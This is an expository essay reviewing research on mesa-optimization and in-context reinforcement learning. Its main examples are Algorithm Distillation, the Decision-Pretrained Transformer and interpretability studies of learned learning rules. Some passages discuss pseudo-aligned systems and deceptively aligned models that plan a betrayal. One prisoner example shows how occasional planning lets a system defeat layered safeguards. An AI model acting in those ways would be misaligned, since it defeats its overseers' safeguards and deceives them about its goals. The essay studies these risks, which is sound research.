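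But a short program can be slow to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that search uses computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy, and that gradient descent favors short programs too weakly to make up for this. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers.

Shah doubted that even difficult tasks require search. He thought a large enough collection of learned heuristics could play chess well. Another participant proposed a game in which each player adds a letter to a string and a cryptographic function then scrambles it, leaving no pattern for heuristics to use. Shah accepted the example and limited his claim to realistic tasks. A bandit with a handful of arms is much easier than either game. A model can play it well by keeping a few counts, so training puts little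 pressure on it to learn search.

### Search and control

The bandit networks fit more naturally into the category that Demski had called *control* a year earlier in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He argued that people use "optimization" for two things. In *selection*, which he later called search, a process can try any option, get feedback and then try another, and only the final choice matters. Training a neural network works this way, because it doesn't matter how badly the early versions perform. In control, a process acts once in the world and can't go back. A heat-seeking missile gets one flight, and each correction affects the ones that follow.

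By this standard a bandit is a control problem, because every pull earns or loses real reward. The player can't test the arms without affecting that reward and then submit only the best one. The problem does resemble selection in that the player can return to any arm at any time.

Control and search often occur together. A chess program has to make every move count, which is control, and it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, which is search. Demski placed several systems on a scale leading up to the chess program. A bottle cap senses nothing and does nothing. A thermostat corrects the temperature, and a plant pursues complicated ends through many similar corrections, apparently without an explicit target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going but still steer by a formula instead of comparing plans. Demski thought systems become "agent-like"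 somewhere before the chess program, and so before the 2019 definition begins to apply.

He had no precise definition of either category and said he was still somewhat confused about them. The distinction is still enough to show that the third step doesn't follow as written, because a network can steer toward reward, and get better at it with experience, through control alone.

### Optimization as the task, or as a means to it

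The fourth step assumes that any optimizer produced by training is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues make an exception for *meta-optimization*, in which the task is itself optimization. Their example is a learned system that helps tune gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, and the network optimizes because this helps it do the task. They say that meta-learning is often meta-optimization but can also use mesa-optimization, and they give the 2016 projects as examples of this second kind.

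The boundary between meta-optimization and mesa-optimization is hard to find in practice. *MAGE* (2026) describes a method for training language models to improve over a series of attempts, with a memory that carries over between them. According to the paper, its objective explicitly encourages the model to improve its own learning from one episode to the next, which suggests that optimization is the task. However, the objective is very similar to RL²'s, which is the expected reward summed over several episodes, and neither formula includes a term for learning. The result therefore counts as meta-optimization if the task is described as "learn quickly" and as mesa-optimization if it is described as "earn reward in an unfamiliar world".

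For safety, the label matters less than which risks remain. Hubinger and colleagues warn that optimization may arise where nobody intended it and that an optimizer may pursue the wrong objective. Designers who set out to build an inner learner have largely accepted the optimization, but its objective may still be wrong, whichever label applies. The fourth step is therefore the least troublesome of the four, provided that the network is an optimizer at all.

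### Definitions that do without search

Many of the people in this exchange thought that the 2019 definition was too strict. Matthew Barnett made the case in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). Human beings are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, since evolution selected them for reproduction and they pursue other things. Yet Barnett suspected that a person usually considers three or four options at most, and that habits and heuristics do the rest. If the definition excludes people, it excludes its own best example. (Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) raises a similar possibility. People may choose goals and plans that fit their identities, which would make the outermost loop of human decision-making a control process.)

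The definition also leaves out some clear failures of inner alignment. Barnett imagined a network trained in a maze game in which going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward. The network could follow walls until a key is in view and then move toward it. It would go to keys even where they were worthless, without running a search. He preferred the term *malign generalization*, for a system that, once deployed, does something so bad that its designers would rather it had failed completely.

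Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, partly agreed. He separated two claims that the paper had combined. He was willing to drop the first, that optimization is a good description of agents. The second, which he called "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it, and this requires some notion of a goal but no search. In the same discussion, Shah described the problem at three levels. At the most general, a trained system generalizes badly in any way. At the middle level, it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, and the goal is the wrong one. At the most specific, the system contains an explicit search, world model and objective. Shah worried that readers of the 2019 paper had the most specific level in mind, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle one.

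Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this in a footnote. Their real concern was optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this.

Recent writing uses the term "mesa-optimizer" inconsistently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, stays close to the original definition, describing a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs optimization itself, for instance by planning. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. This makes misalignment part of the definition and so rules out the robustly aligned mesa-optimizers that the 2019 paper allows for.

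### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four systems, all assumed to be products of outer training. The assumption is needed because people design ordinary thermostats. "Pursues a goal" refers to Shah's middle level.

| System | Searches internally | Controls | Pursues a goal | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Barely | No |
| Win counter for a two-task bandit | No | Yes | In a narrow sense | No |
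| Network that updates value estimates | Disputed | Yes | In its own kind of task | In part |
| Network that plans over a learned model | Yes | Yes, if it acts on its plans | Yes | If it learns the model from experience |

Having an explicit objective is not enough to make a system an optimizer. The thermostat has a target temperature, but it never compares possible actions. The win counter, the running total that suffices for a two-task bandit, has no explicit objective, although an observer could reasonably describe the network as trying to win.

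The network that updates value estimates is the difficult case. Suppose it follows the rule that Wang and colleagues fitted to their network's choices:

V ← V + α(r − V)

This update is a step of gradient descent on the loss ½(r − V)², where r is the reward and V is the network's estimate of it, because the slope of the loss with respect to V is −(r − V). Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, so by their own standard this network arguably contains one. However, it optimizes the accuracy of its estimates, using the reward as data to fit, rather than the amount of reward.

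If the network then picks the arm with the higher V, it compares two options by an explicit score. Under a literal reading of the definition, that is a search, though a tiny one. But an image classifier also picks the label with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say classifiers in general are not optimizers. To exclude them, the definition would have to set a minimum amount of search, and it doesn't. Shah did not regard learning algorithms of this sort as search either, but thought their clear objectives made them fit the mesa-optimization story well enough.

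Only the planner clearly satisfies every definition. It uses a model to predict the results of several courses of action, scores them and carries out the best. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a system whose designers built a tree search into the network, and suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar. Searching and learning are separate abilities, and a network can have just one of them. For example, a planner whose model is fixed in the weights may be unable to learn anything new after training.

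### Which dangers depend on search

Pseudo-alignment does not require search. In *malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett describes a lunar lander trained only with red landing pads. It follows three fixed rules that set its thrusters according to whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander flies competently to the crater. These rules alone produce the failure that Hubinger and colleagues feared in their maze with red doors.

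Hubinger replied that systems probably need optimization for their abilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain. Gillen supports this view in *Jeremy Gillen's shortform*, arguing that to get past obstacles it has never met, a system must choose actions based on where it expects them to lead, and so needs some model of their consequences. Barnett answered that a set of fixed rules could call on powerful subroutines, some of which might themselves search. Hubinger considered such a system just an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation.

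A commenter on Barnett's 2019 post used three prisoners to show what planning adds. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never looks for one. Bob behaves like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour planning an escape. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That is low enough to hold Carol, but Bob will look for a moment when all five fail at once, so the calculation doesn't apply to him. A system that runs almost entirely on heuristics can therefore use a little search to defeat safeguards that would stop a system that never searches.

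Deceptive alignment depends more directly on planning, because the network has to predict the benefit of complying during training. Demski thought that control alone could make a system severely misaligned, but could not produce an explicitly planned betrayal.

He left open the possibility that systems without search could be harmful, because a learned reinforcement learning algorithm could adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody anticipated. This matters for any safety case that relies on a system lacking some ability. Testers can in principle list what a system can do if it only recognizes tasks from its training, but a general learner may acquire the missing ability after the tests are over.

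Some proposed remedies also depend on search. Hubinger hoped that if dangerous models do search internally, researchers could separate the search from the objective and inspect the objective directly. Barnett warned that this would fail on a network with no explicit objective. Hubinger thought a fixed list of objectives for different situations would still be readable. He was more concerned about a system whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization, as he thought people's objectives seem to.

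## A disputed case: Algorithm Distillation

The networks in the 2020 debate had learned by reinforcement. In 2022, Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer by imitation alone, using recordings of other agents as they learned. Their paper, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, reported that the transformer could then learn new tasks with its weights fixed. To some readers, this looked like strong evidence that a mesa-optimizer already existed. The researcher Sam Marks thought so too at first, but on a closer reading he argued that a one-sentence rule could account for most of what the transformer did.

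### Training on a record of learning

Laskin and colleagues started from a weakness in earlier systems that imitate recorded behaviour. Gato, a DeepMind model trained on expert play in many tasks, needs an expert demonstration before it can take on a new task and doesn't improve by trial and error. They suspected that the training data was the cause, because records of expert play don't show learning, and the systems that did use records of learning had contexts too short to show any progress.

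Algorithm Distillation has two stages. In the first, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the *source algorithm*, trains a separate agent on each of many tasks. The researchers save every observation, action and reward, from the agent's first clumsy episodes to its last. Each such record is a *learning history*. In the second stage, a transformer reads part of a history and predicts the source agent's next action. Its loss is

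L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_(t−1), o_t)

where n runs over the histories and t over the steps. The term h_(t−1) is the record up to the previous step, o_t is the current observation, and a_t is the action that the source agent took. If there are five possible actions, a uniform guess costs −ln(0.2), or about 1.61, while giving the right action a probability of 0.8 costs about 0.22. Rewards appear in the input but not in the loss, so training favours accurate prediction whether or not the predicted action earned anything.

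The context has to cover several episodes. Suppose the agent sees only its own coordinates in a room with an invisible goal. At the start of an episode, nothing in that episode shows where the goal is or how much the source agent has learned about it, so the best prediction is an average over all goals and all stages of learning. Earlier episodes show where rewards came from and how well the agent was playing. Since the source agent kept improving, its next actions were on average a little better than the ones before. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), correct prediction therefore requires the model to approximate the source's policy improvement operator, the step that turns a policy into a better one.

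At test time the context starts empty. The transformer chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and all three go into a queue that holds only the most recent steps. Laskin and colleagues varied the length of this queue and saw the first signs of improvement when it held about one episode. Near-optimal learning required a queue of two to four episodes.

### What the transformer could do

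Most of the tests involve finding something invisible. In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and can step in four directions or stay put. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal square. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the furthest squares are 8 steps away. A harder version has a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each can be on any of 81 squares, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, modelled on a classic test for rats, the agent sees images of a three-dimensional pool and must find a hidden platform that can be anywhere in it.

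For the grid tasks, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from an algorithm that runs 100 copies of the agent in parallel. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 from an algorithm that runs 16 copies. They compared the transformer with RL², the 2016 method, which they trained for a billion steps as an approximate upper limit. The transformer eventually matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. In Key-to-Door, it came close to the best possible score, although its training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks.

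Algorithm Distillation needed many training tasks to produce in-context learning on new ones. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks showed no in-context learning on new tasks. Those trained on between 37 and 151 tasks showed a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best.

The most informative comparison is with a transformer of the same design that was trained only to imitate experts. Its contexts were equally long, so any difference had to come from the data. In Dark Room and Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse. In another test, the researchers filled both transformers' contexts with play by a partly trained agent. The expert imitator stayed roughly at the level it was shown, while the transformer trained on learning histories improved until its play was near-optimal.

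The transformer also learned faster than the source algorithm, partly because of how steps are counted. If 100 parallel agents each take 1,000 steps to become competent, the algorithm has used 100,000 steps, but each agent's history shows only 1,000. A transformer that reproduces one history at its recorded pace therefore needs one hundredth as many steps. The researchers got a similar gain with a single agent by keeping only every tenth episode, which reduced 2,000 episodes of learning to 200. The transformer had also seen many related tasks before the test, while the source algorithm started each task from scratch. The source algorithm still reached a slightly higher final score.

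### Marks's simpler rule

The training and test tasks in the experiment were nearly identical. Dark Room is one room with 81 possible goals, and the paper counts each goal as a separate task. Marks thought that many people had misunderstood this and imagined a transformer that trained on some Atari games and then learned to play a different one.

In such a room, the agent can learn everything it needs to know from one reward. Marks proposed that the transformer follows a rule like "if the context contains a rewarded episode, go back to where the reward was, and otherwise wander." He allowed for refinements, such as trying a different part of the room after a failure, or playing badly when the context shows bad play. None of this involves planning or estimating the value of actions. The transformer would be a conditional model fitted to one family of tasks.

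The rule fits the finding on context length, because it needs only one successful episode in memory. It's also compatible with the smooth learning curves, which average 100 runs. If each run jumped from wandering to success at a different moment, the average would still rise gradually.

This also explains why the expert imitator failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their records never show an agent going somewhere, getting no reward and trying elsewhere, and the reward in that data carries no information. Marks guessed that the expert imitator picks a goal from its training and keeps walking there whatever happens. Laskin and colleagues similarly argued that this transformer could not explore because its training data contained no exploration. The two sides disagree about the successful transformer, whose "exploration" Marks suspected was an imitation of a beginner's random movements.

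Marks said that his complaint applied equally to the paper's other experiments. This seems right for Key-to-Door, where the agent only needs to remember two places. Watermaze is harder because the agent must recognize places from images, but once it can, the same rule works. The bandit experiment requires more than this rule. Laskin and colleagues used ten arms and 100 pulls, with rewards mostly on odd-numbered arms in training and even-numbered arms in the test. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the designed algorithm it was trained to imitate, while RL² did well only on the training distribution. If payoffs are random, returning to the last rewarded arm is a poor strategy, so the transformer presumably kept a tally for each arm.

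Later work on the training data partly supports Marks. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) replaces the source algorithm's histories with ones that start with random actions and gradually reduce the randomness until a fixed policy is in control. No agent learns in these histories, yet transformers trained on them improve in context. In simple rooms, then, a transformer needs only examples of play that goes from bad to good. But in the later *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where some actions also carry a cost, a transformer trained on artificial histories failed in environments outside its training distribution, which the paper attributes to the lack of real learning dynamics in the data. Run and Ding likewise treat the distribution of histories as the critical design choice, because it can determine whether a model memorizes, identifies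 the task or learns.

Marks also said he would change his mind if a transformer trained on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general learning algorithm. The answer mattered less to another participant in the discussion, who already expected that a model trained to imitate agents could imitate a crude learning algorithm and would hardly have been surprised by a clear success.

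### Predicting the best action instead of the next one

The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* drops the idea of copying a learner. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave a transformer a set D of past steps from some task and a situation s from the same task. They trained it to name the best action a* in that situation:

L(θ) = − Σ_j log M_θ(a* | s, D_j)

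Here M_θ is the transformer's probability for the action, and D_j is the first j steps of the data. The steps in D can come from random play, but this method needs a solution to every training task to supply the correct answers.

This loss has no term for exploration, but the trained model explores. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the left arm of a two-armed bandit is the best. A model that predicts accurately gives "left" a probability of 0.7. If it samples its action from that prediction, it tries the right arm 30% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the prediction becomes more certain and the model stops exploring.

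Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to *posterior sampling*, an established method with good guarantees. As *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes it, the model forms a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, draws one task from it, and acts optimally for that task. The proof assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution exactly. It also requires the model's input to include the actions it has already taken in the current episode. Without them, the model might draw a new task at every step instead of acting on one for the whole episode.

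In Dark Room, posterior sampling behaves almost the same as Marks's rule, except that its search is better organized. At first every square is equally likely to be the goal, so the agent picks one and walks to it. It rules out squares it has crossed without reward. Once it finds the goal, it is certain of the location and goes straight there in every later episode. Lee and colleagues report this behaviour. Given data from random play that earned 1.1 on average in a 10 by 10 room, their model earned 61.5, and whenever the data contained a step onto the goal, the model took a direct path there.

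They tested on 20 goals that were absent from training, and the theory doesn't cover this success. Their bound on regret, the reward lost by not knowing the task, grows as

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(AK)

for K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, leaving out logarithmic factors. Four times as many episodes can at most double the total loss, which is good. But C is an upper limit on how much more probable any task is in testing than it was in training. For a goal that never occurred in training, no finite C exists. A model that fitted the 80 training goals exactly would give each of the other 20 a probability of zero. The transformer must have filled in the missing squares by some kind of generalization between neighbours, which is useful but a long way from learning a new kind of task.

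One of their bandit results does go beyond remembering where rewards were. The arms shared a hidden linear structure, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training data came from Thompson sampling, an algorithm that ignores this structure. The transformer still clearly beat Thompson sampling and almost matched an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the structure. It had learned the structure during outer training, much as the 2016 networks learned that their two arms were linked.

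### Adding a search

Many reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately change their policy slowly, so an agent may keep making a mistake for some time after it has found something better. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, pointed out that Algorithm Distillation copies this delay from the algorithm it imitates. They trained the transformer to predict an action's consequences as well as the action itself. At test time, their program uses the transformer to propose several actions and predict the reward and next observation for each. In grid tasks, the program also extends the most promising paths further. The agent then takes the first action of the best path and repeats the process.

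This system searches by the 2019 definition, but it is poor evidence that training produces search on its own. The researchers wrote the search procedure, and outer training supplied only the model that the procedure uses.

One of their tasks rules out the simplest form of Marks's explanation. In Darkroom-Permuted, the goal is always in the corner opposite the start, but the effects of the five actions are shuffled, and the test uses shuffles that were not in training. The agent must therefore work out what the actions do before knowing the goal's location can help. The transformers learned this in context, and did so better with planning than without. However, the agent only has to learn the effects of five actions, and it could also just repeat the sequence of actions that last earned a reward.

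Son and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing a button. One version has ten training tasks and five different test tasks, which is closer to the evidence Marks asked for. Without demonstrations or descriptions of the five new tasks, their system succeeded in 46.9% of attempts, compared with 36.7% for the same architecture without planning and a published 35.8% for RL².

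The rewards make this easier than it sounds. Meta-World's designers shaped them to rise as the arm gets closer to success, and according to the paper, following each increase is often enough to succeed. On these tasks the planner looks one step ahead, choosing among ten sampled actions. A rule of doing more of whatever raises the reward might explain much of the result. That rule is more general than Marks's, and it's close to what many people would call reinforcement learning.

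### Tests on different kinds of task

The next step was to train on many more kinds of task. *Vintix* (2025) scaled Algorithm Distillation across several domains. It found that the model corrected itself on training tasks, but had only preliminary evidence that it adapted to variations on them. Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. It trained a model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robotics, driving and the heating of buildings, and held back 46 tasks for testing.

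A score of 0% means random play, and 100% means the level of the demonstrator that supplied the training actions. Given demonstrations of the unseen tasks, the model scored 102% in driving, and 100%, 92% and 78% in three domains of industrial and building control. Starting with an empty context is the better test of in-context reinforcement learning. The model then did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. The two exceptions were sets of robotic manipulation tasks. One was a version of Meta-World with 45 training tasks and five new ones, where earlier studies had argued that adapting without extra information is unrealistic.

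The good scores are hard to interpret. On its training tasks, the model was near the demonstrator's level from the first episode in four domains, before it had much experience to learn from. On unseen tasks, longer demonstrations helped in only three domains. In the others, a high score may just mean that the new task is similar enough to an old one for the same policy to work. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that exploration remains weak. Their model also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same format, so it can't attempt a task from an entirely new domain.

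OmniRL instead removes the familiar structure. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes it as a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial worlds with random transitions and rewards. An agent in such a world can't rely on having a goal square to return to. The tradeoff is that OmniRL works only with discrete states and actions.

What counts as a different kind of task is unclear. *One for All* (2026) argues that one transformer can handle tasks from different domains if their value functions, which give the expected future reward from each state, belong to the same mathematical family. By that standard, a maze and a card game might be similar tasks. The paper also says that researchers still have little principled understanding of how and why transformers generalize across tasks.

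The result closest to what Marks wanted comes from a language model. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ORBIT to train Qwen3, an open model, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with the same hidden facts, such as the secret word, and kept the full transcript in its context. Its reward was the number of successes over all three rounds, which is the same objective as RL²'s and involves no imitation of a learner. The researchers then tested the model on two games it had not trained on: finding a way through an unknown maze, and Mastermind, in which the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses.

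| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | Maze, success in third round | Mastermind, success in third round |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single rounds | 45% | 21% |
| Trained on three linked rounds (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

The ORBIT model's success rose from round to round, while that of the model trained on single rounds levelled off or declined. Both models practised the same five games, so if ORBIT had only taught better play in general, single-round training should have helped in Mastermind too, but it didn't. The gap was smaller in the maze. After failing the first round, the ORBIT model visited 4.69 new squares in the second, compared with 4.11 for the single-round model and 1.64 for the untrained model, so either kind of reinforcement learning produced most of the extra exploration.

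A model that has failed twice has no success to go back to, so "return to where the reward was" can't explain these figures. A broader habit of reading the transcript, avoiding what failed and using the clues might explain them. Wordle trains nearly the same skill as Mastermind, since both give structured feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. The prompt also includes a statement that the task stays the same and an instruction to use information from earlier rounds. Unlike the transformer in Dark Room, Qwen3 had already been trained on a great deal of text, probably including descriptions of mazes and Mastermind. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outer training can strengthen a way of learning that carries over to new games, but much weaker evidence that those five games created it.

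### How much learning fits in a context

Marks also doubted that this kind of learning could go very far. One good episode is enough in Dark Room, but in a large environment with random events, an agent needs many observations to estimate what usually happens. Early observations drop out of the context window before later ones arrive. He expected the abilities models gain this way to be negligible compared with those they gain from training. Two years later he still thought so, though he acknowledged that other forms of extra computation at test time might matter a lot.

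Context length limits all these systems. Lin and colleagues stopped at three rounds per game because the context held only 32,768 tokens. In Meta-World, Polubarov and colleagues' model can fit at most 40 episodes in its context. As recently as September 2026, *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* described the dependence on long histories as a bottleneck that makes Algorithm Distillation hard to extend to complex domains.

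However, the argument is strongest against a network that has to keep its raw experience. In a bandit task, counts are enough to summarize thousands of random pulls, so randomness alone is not an obstacle if the network can keep a good summary. The difficulty is choosing what to keep when the task is unfamiliar.

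## What has been found inside these networks

Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which mechanism a trained network uses, so they have examined the weights and activations. Their evidence falls into three levels of strength.

An *existence proof* shows that an architecture can run some algorithm by giving weights that would do so, but a trained network may have different weights. A *match* shows that numbers inside a trained network correspond to the algorithm's variables. For a bandit player, a researcher might train a *probe*, a small separate model, to read the number of wins on each arm from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. An *intervention* changes the internal state and checks whether behaviour changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if a researcher edits the hidden state to record three more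 wins on the left arm, the player should choose left more often.

A network's activations can encode a learning signal that has no effect on its behaviour. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its output. The vectors encoded how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and editing that quantity shifted the structures the model produced. The vectors also encoded error signals of the kind that could drive learning from examples. A probe could read these signals as well as it read the verb preferences, but they had no causal role in what the model produced.

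A common intervention is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from a run where some behaviour occurs into a run where it doesn't. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the evidence is strong when the patch restores the behaviour, removing the state destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and these results hold on new examples. The interventions described below meet some of these conditions, but not all four.

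A researcher who finds V and r − V inside a bandit network has found a learning rule, which determines how experience changes an estimate. This finding doesn't show whether the network also has an objective in the 2019 sense, meaning a ranking of outcomes that the system uses to choose between them.

### Beliefs in a recurrent network

Mikulik and colleagues tested a theoretical claim that training on many tasks produces *Bayes-optimal* agents, which combine the task distribution with the evidence in the best possible way. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough that they could compute the optimal agent exactly. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task, with episodes of 20 steps.

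The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal players. Different training runs varied at first and then converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the network and the ideal player by treating each as a machine with a state that changes with every input and determines the output. Machine A *simulates* machine B if a fixed translation turns each state of B into a state of A, so that the states still match after every input and the outputs are the same. The researchers trained a small network to translate in each direction, then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs differed.

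Translating the trained network's states into the ideal player's states worked well, but the reverse translation often gave the wrong outputs. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias illustrate why. The ideal predictor stores only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but the network may store them differently. After 20 flips there are 21 possible counts and more than a million possible sequences, so a translation can turn each sequence into a count but can't recover the sequence from the count. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need, since nothing in the training discourages it.

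The match between states is weaker evidence than it looks, because on the bandits even untrained networks often had states that translated well. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible enough translator can recover the counts without the network having learned anything. The trained networks differ in that their outputs match too. Mikulik and colleagues did not test whether editing the states would change the choices accordingly.

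*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applies the same comparison to RL² agents and to a variant with added modules that learn to predict. Both came close to the ideal reward on a two-armed bandit, but the variant's internal states were closer to the ideal player's beliefs. Only the variant came close to the ideal reward on the hardest version of the Tiger task, where the agent has to work out from unreliable observations which door hides a tiger. So a network can play almost perfectly even when its internal states match the ideal player's beliefs less closely, but it may then do worse when the task gets harder.

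None of these findings shows that the network represents an objective. The counts are beliefs about the arms, and an agent trained to find the worst arm would need the same counts. The preference for reward lies in how the agent turns counts into choices, which outer training shapes. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) illustrates this. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its expected return, but changing the training procedure produced agents that were also sensitive to risk, or to their own lack of knowledge about a situation.

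### A gradient step in one attention layer

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) takes the word "mesa-optimization" from the 2019 paper. Its transformers predict the next item in a sequence and take no actions. In the simplest case, each item is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix, different for each sequence, turns it into the next item. A good predictor has to estimate that matrix from the sequence so far.

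von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that a trained transformer does this by building a temporary linear model Φ in its activations and improving it by gradient descent on

L(Φ) = ½ Σ_k ‖s_(k+1) − Φ s_k‖²

where the sum runs over the steps already seen. This is the squared error that Φ makes when it predicts each item from the one before, and they call it the mesa-objective.

They proved that one layer of attention can carry out a step of this descent. Starting from Φ₀ with step size η, the step gives

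Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σ_k (s_(k+1) − Φ₀ s_k) s_kᵀ

To predict what follows the current item s_t, the network needs Φ₁ s_t, which is

Φ₁ s_t = Φ₀ s_t + η Σ_k (s_(k+1) − Φ₀ s_k)(s_k · s_t)

Each past step contributes its prediction error, weighted by how similar the item at that step was to the current one. An attention layer has the same form, since it adds up contributions from earlier positions, each weighted by a comparison between that position and the current one. The proof uses *linear* attention, which applies those weights directly. Standard transformers first pass them through a softmax, which turns them into positive fractions that add up to 1.

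Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4 and the hidden rule is doubling. With Φ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the past errors are 2 and 4, and the layer's prediction is

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4

A model with Φ = 1 would make this prediction. The right answer is 8, which needs Φ = 2, so one step has covered half the distance.

The construction requires each position to hold both the current item and the previous one, but the input has only one item per position, so an earlier layer has to copy the previous item across. In trained transformers with seven standard attention layers, a linear probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the task hid part of the system's state, so that one previous item was not enough, the probe could recover several. These results match the construction, but they concern the preparation for a gradient step more than the step itself.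 From their full set of experiments, von Oswald and colleagues conclude that gradient-based learning explains their trained models' predictions on these artificial tasks.

Here "mesa-optimization" means fitting a model to the context. The usage is defensible, since Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer. But L only measures how badly Φ predicts numbers that have already appeared. It doesn't rank states of the world, and the transformer has no actions that could bring one about. The layer in the proof doesn't calculate L, and its weights contain only the step that would reduce it. The result is a learning rule whose criterion is nearly the same as the base objective, which is also squared prediction error. This doesn't show that the transformer has acquired a goal of its own.

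### Temporal-difference learning, layer by layer

A prediction of the next item can be checked as soon as that item arrives. Predicting future reward is harder because the total may take a long time to come in, so temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate using the next one, without waiting for the total. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with linear attention can run this algorithm, with one update per layer. Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended this work in the proof about training loss described earlier.

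The update is the one given earlier, except that it averages over the n steps of the record and includes a factor C_l that sets the size of the step:

δ_j = R_(j+1) + γ w_l·φ_(j+1) − w_l·φ_j

w_(l+1) = w_l + (1/n) C_l Σ_j δ_j φ_j

Here δ_j is the temporal-difference error, and φ_j and w_l again stand for the state at step j and the value estimates after layer l.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms. Leaving room A pays 0 and leaving room B pays 1. The record contains one step of each kind, so n = 2. Let γ be 0.9, give each room its own entry in w, and let C_l leave the step unchanged. All estimates start at 0. In the first layer, the errors are

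δ_A = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

δ_B = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1

Dividing by 2 raises the estimate for B to 0.5 and leaves A at 0. In the second layer, the error for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because A leads to B, whose estimate is now 0.5.

| After layer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.976 |
| True value | 4.74 | 5.26 |

Each layer carries reward information one step further back. In the construction, the slot in the activations that first holds a step's reward later holds that step's error.

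Wang, Blaser and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer from random weights on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. All its layers shared the same weights, and training could change any of them. The network was trained only to produce good value estimates, yet the learned weights, averaged over 30 runs, closely matched the construction, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output. They had also proved that the same architecture can implement a rival method, the residual gradient, but training did not produce it.

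This is a better match than a successful probe can provide. The weights determine what the network does with every input, so someone who has read them all knows the algorithm and has little need to intervene. But the method suits only tiny networks.

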